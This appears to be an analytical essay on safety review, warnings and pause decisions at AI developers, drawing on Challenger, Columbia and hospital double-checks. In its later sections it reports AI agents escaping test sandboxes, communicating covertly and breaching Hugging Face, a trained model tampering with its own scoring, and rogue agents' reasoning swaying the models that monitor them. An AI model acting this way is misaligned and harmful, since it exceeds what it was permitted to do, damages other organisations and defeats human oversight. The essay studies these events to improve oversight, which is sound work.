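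An added component can also bring down the whole system. Sagan's example was aircraft engines. He assumed that 40% of engine failures take out all the other engines, for instance by starting a fire, according to Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, which quotes the article at length. If each engine failed on 1% of flights, a far higher rate than is realistic, a plane with one engine would crash on 1% of flights, a plane with two on 0.8%, and a plane with three on 1.2%. Sagan says that Boeing used this type of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

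Some safety tests at AI developers resemble the third engine, because an extra round of testing can cause a danger as well as find one. Testers measure how well a model can hack by reducing its safeguards and giving it hard problems. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began in such a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three more cases, in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside tester's environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic adds that these evaluations reward persistence and run many thousands of times.

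Sagan also thought that people take bigger risks when they have a backup. He applied this to the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joint had two rubber seals. The contractor's managers stopped supporting a launch delay after an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold could stiffen both seals. Other scholars explain the decision to launch differently.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put all three of Sagan's mechanisms into a computer simulation of a guard force. Infiltration, where new guards may be working for the enemy, made security worse as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and aggravated the infiltration problem. Overconfidence did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to the other failures. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan also notes that at least one critic thought Sagan had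 overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it. This practice provides better evidence about extra checks than thought experiments about guards, because researchers can compare what the patient received with what the doctor ordered.

Westbrook and colleagues did this at a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Seven trained observers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards while they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

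The hospital's policy required an independent double-check, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect, for 3,563 of those doses. The observers saw 36 independent checks. For 92.5% of the doses, the nurses did what the researchers call a primed check, in which one nurse gives the other information that could steer them, such as the name of the drug. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without, counting departures from hospital policy as errors. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the researchers found no significant link between mandatory double-checking and either the number or the potential severity of errors.

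Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. The researchers estimated that this added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of doses, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Checks may work better when nurses choose to do them, but the nurses who did so were also less likely to be multitasking, so undivided attention may explain some of the difference.

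The study was not an experiment, and its comparison group was small, since only 231 of the doses that required a double-check went without a complete one. Its margin of error for the effect of double-checking ranges from cutting the odds of an error by about a third to raising them by a fifth. There were only 36 independent checks, too few for the researchers to say whether independent checking works.

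Other results are mixed. In a randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked caught the planted errors, against 2 of 22 pairs who single-checked. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, but the researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. However, units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that double-checked everything, so the result is hard to interpret as a benefit of checking. The survey also counted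 only reported errors, and some units may report more of their errors than others.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed ten studies of what affects whether nurses follow double-checking rules and four studies of ways to improve adherence. They found that obstacles included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse. They say there is insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors, partly because studies often count a second signature as a check.

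A second checker can also look at an error and miss it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, staff made 29 errors that the double-check could have caught before the drug reached the patient, and it caught none of them. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step together without noticing the error. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on watching and interviewing staff in children's units, called the second check "performative at best". One nurse said staff had asked the children's service whether it wanted to drop the requirement for oral medicines, and it immediately said no.

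Many checks at AI developers could be primed. A panel that receives the testing team's report with the conclusion already written is like a nurse who hears the name of the drug before reading the label. No published study has measured how much this matters at an AI developer. A reviewer could avoid some of the priming by reading the raw results and writing down a verdict before opening the team's summary.

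### How a queue forms

The six minutes a nurse spends on an extra check are easy to see. In an office, most of the delay usually comes from waiting for someone to become free, which depends heavily on how busy that person is.

If one reviewer can complete an average of ten reviews a day, and both the arrival of requests and the length of reviews vary randomly, the standard formula for a simple queue gives the average time from request to decision, in days, as 1/(daily capacity − daily arrivals). That is half a day at eight requests a day, two days at 9.5, and ten days at 9.9. At ten requests a day, the time grows without limit. The review itself takes a tenth of a day on average at all of these rates.

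The delay climbs so steeply because the reviewer cannot use the idle hours of a quiet morning to do work that arrives on a busy afternoon. Leaving the reviewer idle for a fifth of the day keeps the average wait down to half a day, although a manager may think this idle time wastes the company's money.

If the same reviewer must do two checks on every request instead of one, capacity falls from ten requests a day to five. With four requests arriving each day, the average time in review rises sixfold, from a sixth of a day to a full day.

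An overloaded reviewer's delays can be shortened by adding capacity or by reviewing fewer requests, and in the formula the two have nearly the same effect. With 9.5 requests a day and a two-day delay, either raising capacity by 10% or exempting 10% of requests from review cuts the delay to about two-thirds of a day. You therefore can't tell from the delay whether a company has too many procedures or too few reviewers. You would have to look at what the reviews catch.

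In real reviews, requests bunch up before launches, which makes the delays worse. A sensible reviewer also takes urgent cases first, which the average does not show. If requests keep arriving faster than they can be reviewed, the backlog grows until the company holds up the work, lets some of it go ahead without review, or tells the reviewer to hurry.

### Anthropic's frozen training environments

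Anthropic says that in the spring of 2026 it was making reinforcement learning environments faster than its systems could vet them. These environments are tasks with an automatic score, and a model can learn to cheat if the scoring has a flaw. Automated monitors reviewed every environment, but a person had to rule on each one the monitors flagged, and flaws began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them.

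In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and told the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. Every repaired environment had to pass certification again before it returned to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from scoring that a model could cheat to tasks that did not work.

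The freeze was partly due to slow review, but Anthropic had also discovered that some training runs were accidentally rewarding or penalising the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is doing. Misconfigurations in code that had grown messy over time caused the problem.

By Anthropic's account, the problem was mainly too little review capacity rather than too much procedure. The monitors were finding real faults, and the account contains nothing about staff waiting for pointless approvals. Excessive procedure should delay good work, whereas Anthropic's complaint was that bad work got through. The queue formula assumes that everyone waits for the reviewer, but here the overload seems to have let bad work through instead.

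More reviewers would not have fixed everything, because some of the reviewing was poor. Anthropic found that people had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. With repeated checks, any one reviewer can stop a defect, but here an environment was removed from training only if the monitor flagged it and a person agreed. If, for example, the monitor caught 60% of faulty environments and people wrongly dismissed a fifth of those flags, the two checks together would catch 48%, so adding the human check would make detection worse, though it would also reduce false alarms.

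The monitor's false flags may have made people dismissive, since someone who has just rejected twenty bad flags is likely to dismiss the next one quickly. False flags also lengthen the queue. If a reviewer can handle ten flags a day and receives 9.5, a monitor that raised 1.5 fewer false flags a day would cut the delay from two days to half a day. Anthropic plans to make its monitors more precise and to tighten the rules for dismissing a flag, but it has not published error rates for either the monitors or the reviewers.

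The 10% figure also doesn't measure how good the old review was. If exactly 10% of the environments in use were faulty and the freeze found them all, a 60% catch rate under the old review would mean that about 22% of submitted environments were faulty, and a 90% catch rate would mean that more than half were. The new review may also have been stricter, in which case some flagged environments would have been acceptable by the old standard.

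"Too little capacity" is also a generous description, because Anthropic decided how fast to make environments and could have limited production to what its reviewers could handle. It let production outpace review until April and then stopped all changes, which fits the commercial explanation at least as well as any theory of bureaucracy. But it stopped at least two months before the incidents that would have forced it to.

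To find out what these faults can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own scoring. Neither the model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Because the experiment deliberately concentrated the bad environments, it cannot show how much harm a small share of them does in ordinary training. It does suggest that missing a bad environment is more serious than losing an afternoon of work.

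Anthropic told Axios that after the summer's incidents it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks so it could deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a person to review them. This time the work waited for the overloaded reviewers, which is slower than letting it proceed unreviewed but much better for high-risk environments.

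### Faster reviews at Google, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic slowed production to match its reviewers. Companies under competitive pressure have more often tried to speed up the reviews.

In January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out, the New York Times reported on a Google presentation about releasing AI products faster. The presentation described a "Green Lane" that would push the staff who reviewed technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects more quickly. Teams would get ways to conduct their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. In the review process Google has described publicly, reviewers weigh benefits and harms, apply precedents from earlier cases and consult internal experts, and a council of senior executives decides cases that could affect several products.

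A fast lane such as Google's Green Lane does not by itself add reviewers. If each review takes as long as before, projects outside the lane wait longer, and if reviews get shorter, they may catch less. Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023. In February 2024 it suspended its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people, after the model had produced historically inaccurate ones. In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, a former employee blamed "shortcuts" by executives. That is one person's view, and there is no public evidence that the Green Lane let the fault through.

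In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but now sometimes got less than a week, and one of them called this "reckless", as City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed. Asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

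A shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean fewer checks, because automated tests can cover in an afternoon what once took weeks. But some work still takes time, such as having a human expert look for ways around a safeguard, or fixing the problems found in testing. If the company commits to a launch date before testing begins, it may have no time to act on a bad result.

By August 2026, OpenAI was pausing some of its training for two weeks. No evidence links that pause to the shorter testing of 2025. The breach that led to the pause happened during a test, so rushed approval of a public release did not cause the breach. Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

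Meta went furthest, although its plan covered product changes in general, not the training of advanced models. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of risks to privacy and society. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and what to do about them. The team itself would then verify that it had met the requirements. People would review a project if it involved new risks or the team asked for their opinion.

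Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for new and complex ones. The documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to become so. He thought automation could streamline the reviews but would make them worse if pushed too far. Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook, thought AI could reduce duplicated effort and that anyone who wanted both speed and quality would need it, provided people checked its work.

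The queue formula suggests that a company can get rid of most of the waiting without automating 90% of its reviews. If a reviewer who can handle ten requests a day receives 9.5, exempting the 16% that are most clearly harmless cuts the delay from two days to half a day. Exempting 90% cuts it to about a tenth of a day. Most of the time saved comes from the first few exemptions, which are also the easiest to justify. Meta may also have wanted to save on reviewers, and it has not said how overloaded they were.

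Meta also said it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. These audits could show how often the system approves something a human reviewer would have stopped, but Meta does not appear to have published any results.

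## How warnings travel through formal channels

In a large organisation, the person who first notices a danger usually cannot stop the work. An engineer who finds a damaged part, or a researcher who sees a model do something odd, has to get the warning to someone with the authority to act. The warning can fail to reach them even if everyone involved is honest and nobody is overworked.

Some of this loss is deliberate. A director who had to hear every concern from a thousand engineers could act on almost none of them, so each level of a hierarchy settles what it can and passes on the rest. But if each of four levels passes on 80% of the serious warnings it receives, only 41% reach the top. A second, independent route that works equally well would raise that to 65%, though two routes, like two reviewers, can miss the same warnings.

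Warnings also change as people pass them on, since those who shorten a report tend to keep its conclusion and drop its caveats. Because organisations divide their work, two departments may each hold half the evidence for a warning, with neither half alarming by itself.

### The night before Challenger

The best-known study of these problems is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the American sociologist Diane Vaughan. Challenger, one of NASA's space shuttles, broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. The morning was unusually cold, and cold rubber is slow to spring back and fill a gap.

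The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them. When a presidential commission revealed this, many people concluded that the managers had knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule. Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find much the same, but NASA's records showed that its rules allowed the actions she had thought were violations. For instance, managers had followed an established procedure when they signed waivers that let the shuttle keep flying with a joint that didn't meet requirements.

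NASA and Thiokol had known since tests in 1977 that the joint did not behave as designed, and from 1981 they found eroded rings after some flights. According to Vaughan, they responded to each surprise in the same five steps. They noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged the extra risk, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. They usually had a technical reason for accepting it, such as tests showing that a ring could lose more material than the eroded one had and still seal. When the shuttle came back safely, the damage they had just accepted became normal, and the next surprise had to be worse to cause alarm. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

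The warnings were also harder to interpret at the time than they seem now. Vaughan describes some as mixed, because a flight with damaged rings might be followed by one with undamaged rings. Others were weak, such as the damage after a very cold launch in January 1985, which seemed unlikely to recur because Florida rarely gets so cold. Later that year, erosion was so common that engineers regarded it as routine.

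Dekker sees in safety bureaucracies what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, which can occur without anyone hiding anything. Before each flight, NASA reviewed the shuttle's readiness at four levels, starting with the contractors, and the presentations got shorter at each level. Senior officials therefore learned that engineers had analysed the erosion and found it acceptable, but little about how uncertain the analysis was. NASA's safety staff might have asked harder questions, but NASA had cut their numbers, and they relied on the same engineers for information.

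In the teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the seal temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, thought the damage from the cold flight was much worse, but he could not quantify the difference, and NASA officials gave little weight to arguments without numbers. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers then recommended launching.

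Boisjoly later testified that the usual burden of proof was reversed the night before the Challenger launch. The engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, rather than that it was safe, so doubtful evidence that would normally have stopped a launch was not enough to stop this one.

Better evidence existed, but nobody had assembled it. When the commission compared ring damage with temperature for all the earlier flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four of the colder ones. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare and focused on the flights with damage, which hid the pattern.

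The commission condemned the Marshall officials for not mentioning the argument to the more senior officials who gave the final approval. Vaughan replied that the rules did not require them to report it, because seal temperature was not a formal launch criterion and the people responsible for the boosters had reached an agreement at their own level.

Vaughan may be too easy on the managers. Years of sincere misjudgment explain why the joint was still flying in 1986, but that evening was different because Thiokol had recommended against a launch. NASA was plainly displeased, and Thiokol was negotiating its next contract with the agency. People can follow every rule and still yield to pressure, and here the rules let Thiokol's managers decide how much weight to give their engineers' objections.

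### Columbia and the required route

The Challenger engineers at least got a hearing, but during the Columbia mission seventeen years later, a group of NASA engineers did not, partly because they used the wrong channel.

A piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia soon after its launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers could not tell from the launch film how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, counted three requests. The head of the group that analysed launch film asked a shuttle manager in person. A contractor's manager asked another NASA manager by phone. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the damage, emailed a manager in his own engineering department.

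None of the requests for pictures went through the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight, as required. Two of the managers who had received requests contacted the Defense Department anyway. When Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, heard about this, she asked colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. They knew of none, so she called off the request without asking the team assessing the damage. A NASA official then wrote to the military to explain that future requests should come through official channels.

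The board found that because Rocha's request had come through the engineering department, managers took it as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed. The engineers also had to show that the damage was serious enough to require pictures, which they could not do without the pictures. The board noted that they, like Thiokol's engineers, had to prove the situation was unsafe. Rocha drafted an angry e-mail about the refusal and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

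Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, and its seven crew members died. Even a correctly addressed request might have failed, because foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights and managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem, another example of the normalization of deviance. Some of them also believed nothing could be done about a damaged wing in orbit. A later NASA study for the board found that another shuttle might have reached the crew just in time if NASA had recognised the damage in the first week of the flight.

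A single route for requests was reasonable because military cameras are scarce and somebody has to set priorities. But NASA had no rule for requests that arrived by another route. If managers had been required to forward them, Ham would have had to judge whether the pictures were worth taking instead of asking who wanted them.

The board compared the two accidents at length and found the same organisational causes in both. But Vaughan worked for the board and contributed to that comparison, so it does not independently confirm her theory.

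### From space shuttles to AI developers

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's theory to AI companies. It compares Challenger with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which faulty sensor data led automatic software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

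They identify four mechanisms in these cases. Before Challenger, production pressure made safety work look like an obstacle, and past success gave false assurance. Structural secrecy was the main problem at Three Mile Island, where operators handled small faults informally and the people who could have analysed the faults never heard about them. At Boeing, independent oversight had eroded, because company employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled their own engineers.

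The Three Mile Island accident also involved a plainer case of a lost warning. In 1978, after a similar fault at another plant, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in a memo that operators might shut off the emergency cooling when the reactor still needed it. The memo stalled between departments, the operators at Three Mile Island received no new instructions, and they made that mistake a year later.

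Barkett and colleagues see all four mechanisms at AI developers. The companies compete hard, treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, keep safety teams apart from product teams, and largely write and enforce their own rules. Their most important claim is that a company could complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe, because the drift happens inside those processes.

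The choice of cases weakens this argument. All three ended in disaster, and they were chosen because investigators had documented them so well. Organisations that avoided disaster may have had the same four mechanisms. NASA flew 24 shuttle missions before Challenger and 87 between Challenger and Columbia, under much the same pressures and hierarchy, and all of those crews returned safely.

The four mechanisms are stronger evidence of danger if they are rare in projects that avoid disaster. In a hypothetical example, suppose one in a hundred large, risky projects ends in disaster, and all the disastrous ones have the mechanisms. If half of the other projects also have them, finding them at an AI company raises the estimated chance of disaster from 1% to only about 2%. If just one in twenty of the others has them, the estimate rises to about 17%. Nobody has measured the real proportion. Barkett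 and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalized deviance in every industry it covered, but researchers usually study a problem where they expect to find it.

The claim about full compliance fits Challenger better than Boeing, because better compliance would have helped at Boeing. In 2021, the company admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software.

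The paper's remedies include more independent safety teams and no-fault incident reporting. For ignored warnings, it recommends that companies formally record safety objections, answer them in writing, and pass them upwards outside the management chain that is under pressure to launch. These are three new procedures, even though Barkett and colleagues warn that adding rules will probably not be enough. The written answer looks especially likely to become a formality. A manager who faces forty objections the week before a launch could paste the same paragraph into every reply, and the record would still show that every objection had been answered.

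Past examples of written answers aren't very encouraging either. Thiokol faxed NASA a signed recommendation to launch that gave technical reasons, including that the temperature data were inconclusive. Rocha learned by e-mail that the shuttle programme was not asking for outside pictures. The separate route upwards is more promising, because it can bring in someone who is free to decide differently. The paper's proposal that a model should advance to wider use only when there is positive evidence of its safety is also more promising. It would put the burden of proof back where it was before the Challenger teleconference.

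Barkett and colleagues also suggest a fair test of their theory. Developers that are learning should change their safety frameworks when they discover something about safety, while developers that are drifting should loosen them in response to competitors' moves. Nobody has yet made this comparison across the published frameworks, so the theory remains a plausible analogy. The paper's evidence about what happens inside AI companies also comes largely from researchers who resigned in protest, who have usually seen warnings fail.

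### The over-flattering update to GPT-4o

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), a post by OpenAI, describes a decision in which the company received a warning in time but overruled it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, endorsing their doubts, anger or rash plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

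Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model to try it out, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no formal test for flattery, so the company had only these testers' impressions to weigh against the good results. It relied on the results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

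Like Boisjoly, the testers had an observation they couldn't quantify. The people deciding on the launch knew about the unease and discussed it but gave it too little weight, so structural secrecy does not explain this case. The numbers were also less reassuring than they looked, because people tend to enjoy flattery, and a trial that measures what users like will favour a model that flatters them.

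OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence rests on judgment and the measurements look good. How well this works will depend on how often testers have doubts. OpenAI can delay every launch they doubt if that is one in twenty, but if they doubt most launches, staff will soon learn to discount the doubts, as NASA discounted O-ring erosion. OpenAI has not published how often testers raise concerns or how often it has delayed a launch because of them.

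### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The fullest public record of warnings inside an AI developer concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). "Agents" here are copies of a model that use software tools to do tasks.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they decided |
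|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a shared message board, and saw internet access that the rules did not allow | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, a second alert led responders to find that agents had taken control of an internal service | Take the service offline, cancel the agents' credentials and add restrictions |
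| 7 July | | Resume the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | Ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A third alert pointed to suspicious activity inside OpenAI | Investigate |
| 20 July | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the breach | Stop the tests and inform Hugging Face |

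By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

Decision latency was 40 days from 26 May if the measures of 5 July count as a decision that changed the hazard. But they changed it for only a few days, because agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The latency was 55 days if measured to 20 July, when OpenAI stopped the tests.

Structural secrecy describes the first half of this period well. A team saw the agents' message board in May, and the responders on 27 June found it too. Yet OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Stranger still, when OpenAI asked the victim on 17 July whether its own data was safe, apparently nobody at OpenAI suspected that the company's models were the intruders.

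Press accounts lose the distinction between the company knowing and one team knowing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company knew about the escape in late May. OpenAI's account is that one internal team knew, and the whole problem may have been that the knowledge stayed with that team. OpenAI also conceded less than the headline suggests. It wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which falls short of saying that the breach was preventable.

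The decision of 27 June had a different cause. The alert worked, and the responders investigated and correctly identified the test responsible, but they still advised carrying on. OpenAI has not explained why. They may have seen the model's hacking as a sign that a hacking test was going well. If so, they treated a new danger as a kind of risk they already accepted, as NASA's engineers had done with the eroded O-rings.

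Something similar may explain the restart on 7 July. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired faults in its software and limited what agents could reach. This was a sensible response to a security flaw, but it did not deal with models that were looking for a way out and could find another. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

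### Pausing when in doubt

After the attack, OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule, which requires a pause unless a serious alert proves false. The most serious alerts, such as one about a model crossing a critical security boundary, now go at any hour to responders who can end an experiment themselves. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

The rule reverses the burden of proof that Boisjoly complained about, because someone who wants the work to continue has to settle the doubt quickly. In June, the on-call staff seem to have responded to a genuine alert by considering whether the test needed to stop, which depends on a judgment about how bad things are. Under the new rule, they would have to answer the narrower question of whether the alert was false.

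Whether the rule would have prevented the attack depends on the warning. It would have stopped the test on 27 June if OpenAI had classed that alert among the most serious, but an alert about odd network activity might not have qualified. The rule might not have helped in May, when the warning came from people rather than a monitor. OpenAI is writing a separate procedure for concerns that employees raise, which can only work if staff are not afraid to raise them. A rule about stopping also does not address the mistake of 7 July, when OpenAI had already stopped and decided to start again. The company plans to specify who can approve a restart but has not published what evidence that person would need.

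OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying recorded activity from July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the real escape of 20 September, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check. It also reports that the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during the July tests.

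The September result is the more convincing of the two, because nobody knew the answer in advance and this time OpenAI did stop its training. The replay only tests whether an alert would have gone out, but in June an alert did go out and people decided it did not matter.

The new monitoring also adds levels for a warning to pass through. Diario TI describes an automatic filter that is cheap to run, then a model that reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions, then a second model that investigates the whole case. Sensitive work gets a further automated investigation before the case reaches a person. OpenAI sets the first filter to catch as much as possible and also sends on a random 5% of what it does not flag, which helps reveal what the filter misses. But later levels can still dismiss a real warning, particularly if the reviewing model believes the agent it is investigating. When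 METR examined the July incident using similar models, the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed the models' analysis. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called it "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's monitors may do better.

### Too much procedure, or a missing rule

OpenAI had no rule telling on-call staff which findings require a halt, and no clear owner for a problem that was partly about security and partly about the models' behaviour. Nothing in its account suggests that excessive bureaucracy caused the delay. Nobody was waiting for a signature, no committee was holding up a decision to stop, and there is no sign of the overload that Anthropic's reviewers had faced that spring. Staff discovered the problem on 5 July and took the compromised service offline the same day.

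OpenAI's planned remedies match this diagnosis. The company intends to define which behaviours trigger an escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause or restart the work. These procedures would make OpenAI more bureaucratic in Max Weber's neutral sense. They could still turn into clutter. If the list of triggers grows after every incident, on-call staff may use up the half hour consulting a table.

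Division of labour, the other feature of bureaucracy, did contribute. The team that saw the escape in May, the staff on call in June and the leaders in July each had part of the information. A company of OpenAI's size needs specialists, so the practical remedy is to bring their observations together in one place.

Commercial pressure could also explain the decisions. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Better channels would have helped people who missed the signs, but those who ignored them needed different incentives or less power.

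The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. No court has tested the complaint's claims. If a court agrees with this one, the incident would be a poor example of the organisation Barkett and colleagues describe, which fails despite complying with its rules. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

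There is almost no independent evidence about the decisions of May and June. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident from inside OpenAI's offices. But according to The Indian Express, OpenAI set the terms and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, so it did not cover the earlier warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report gives none of its employees' reasoning. Vaughan could show that NASA's managers had followed the rules because she had NASA's archive and the commission's interviews, but nobody outside OpenAI has comparable material.

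In August, OpenAI said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, but it appears not to have published that review by November. That month it gave four outside organisations, including METR, deeper access to its models and monitoring systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will study whether its models are trustworthy and whether its monitors work. They have not yet published their reports. Their announced tasks do not include asking the on-call staff of 27 June what they saw and why they let the test run.

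## The price of tolerating no missed hazard

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue because they judged that an alert did not justify stopping it. The attack that followed is a strong argument for stopping more readily. A company that wanted to miss no hazard would stop at the slightest doubt, but needless halts have downsides too, which can be weighed with simple arithmetic.

### Where to draw the line

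Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that a model is dangerous. Halting a safe model is a false alarm and costs C, mostly in delayed work. Letting a dangerous model go ahead is a missed hazard and costs L. A halt is a mistake only if the model is safe, so halting costs (1−p)C on average, while going ahead costs pL. The developer should halt when pL is greater than (1−p)C, which is the same as:

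p > C/(C+L)

If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should halt any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Tolerating no missed hazards amounts to treating a missed hazard as infinitely worse than a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to zero. No test can prove that a capable model has no chance of doing serious harm, so a developer that followed this rule would halt every model.

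Any developer that releases models has therefore accepted some chance of a missed hazard, whether or not it gives a figure. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five developers' frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept. Newer versions have since replaced at least three of the five frameworks.

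How much evidence a developer needs before acting also depends on the action. Cutting off a model's internet access for a day disrupts little, so even a small suspicion justifies it, while cancelling the model requires much stronger evidence.

The threshold for halting also depends on whose losses are counted. A company bears nearly all the cost of its own delays but perhaps only a tenth of the harm from an attack on somebody else. If L is 99 times C when everyone's losses are counted, a company that counts only its own will set its threshold at about 9% instead of 1%. The threshold rises by the same amount if a halt would prevent only a tenth of the harm because a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. Companies should be wary of this argument about rivals, since they can all make it about each other. An employee whose bosses punish missed attacks but not delays has the opposite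 bias and will halt too often.

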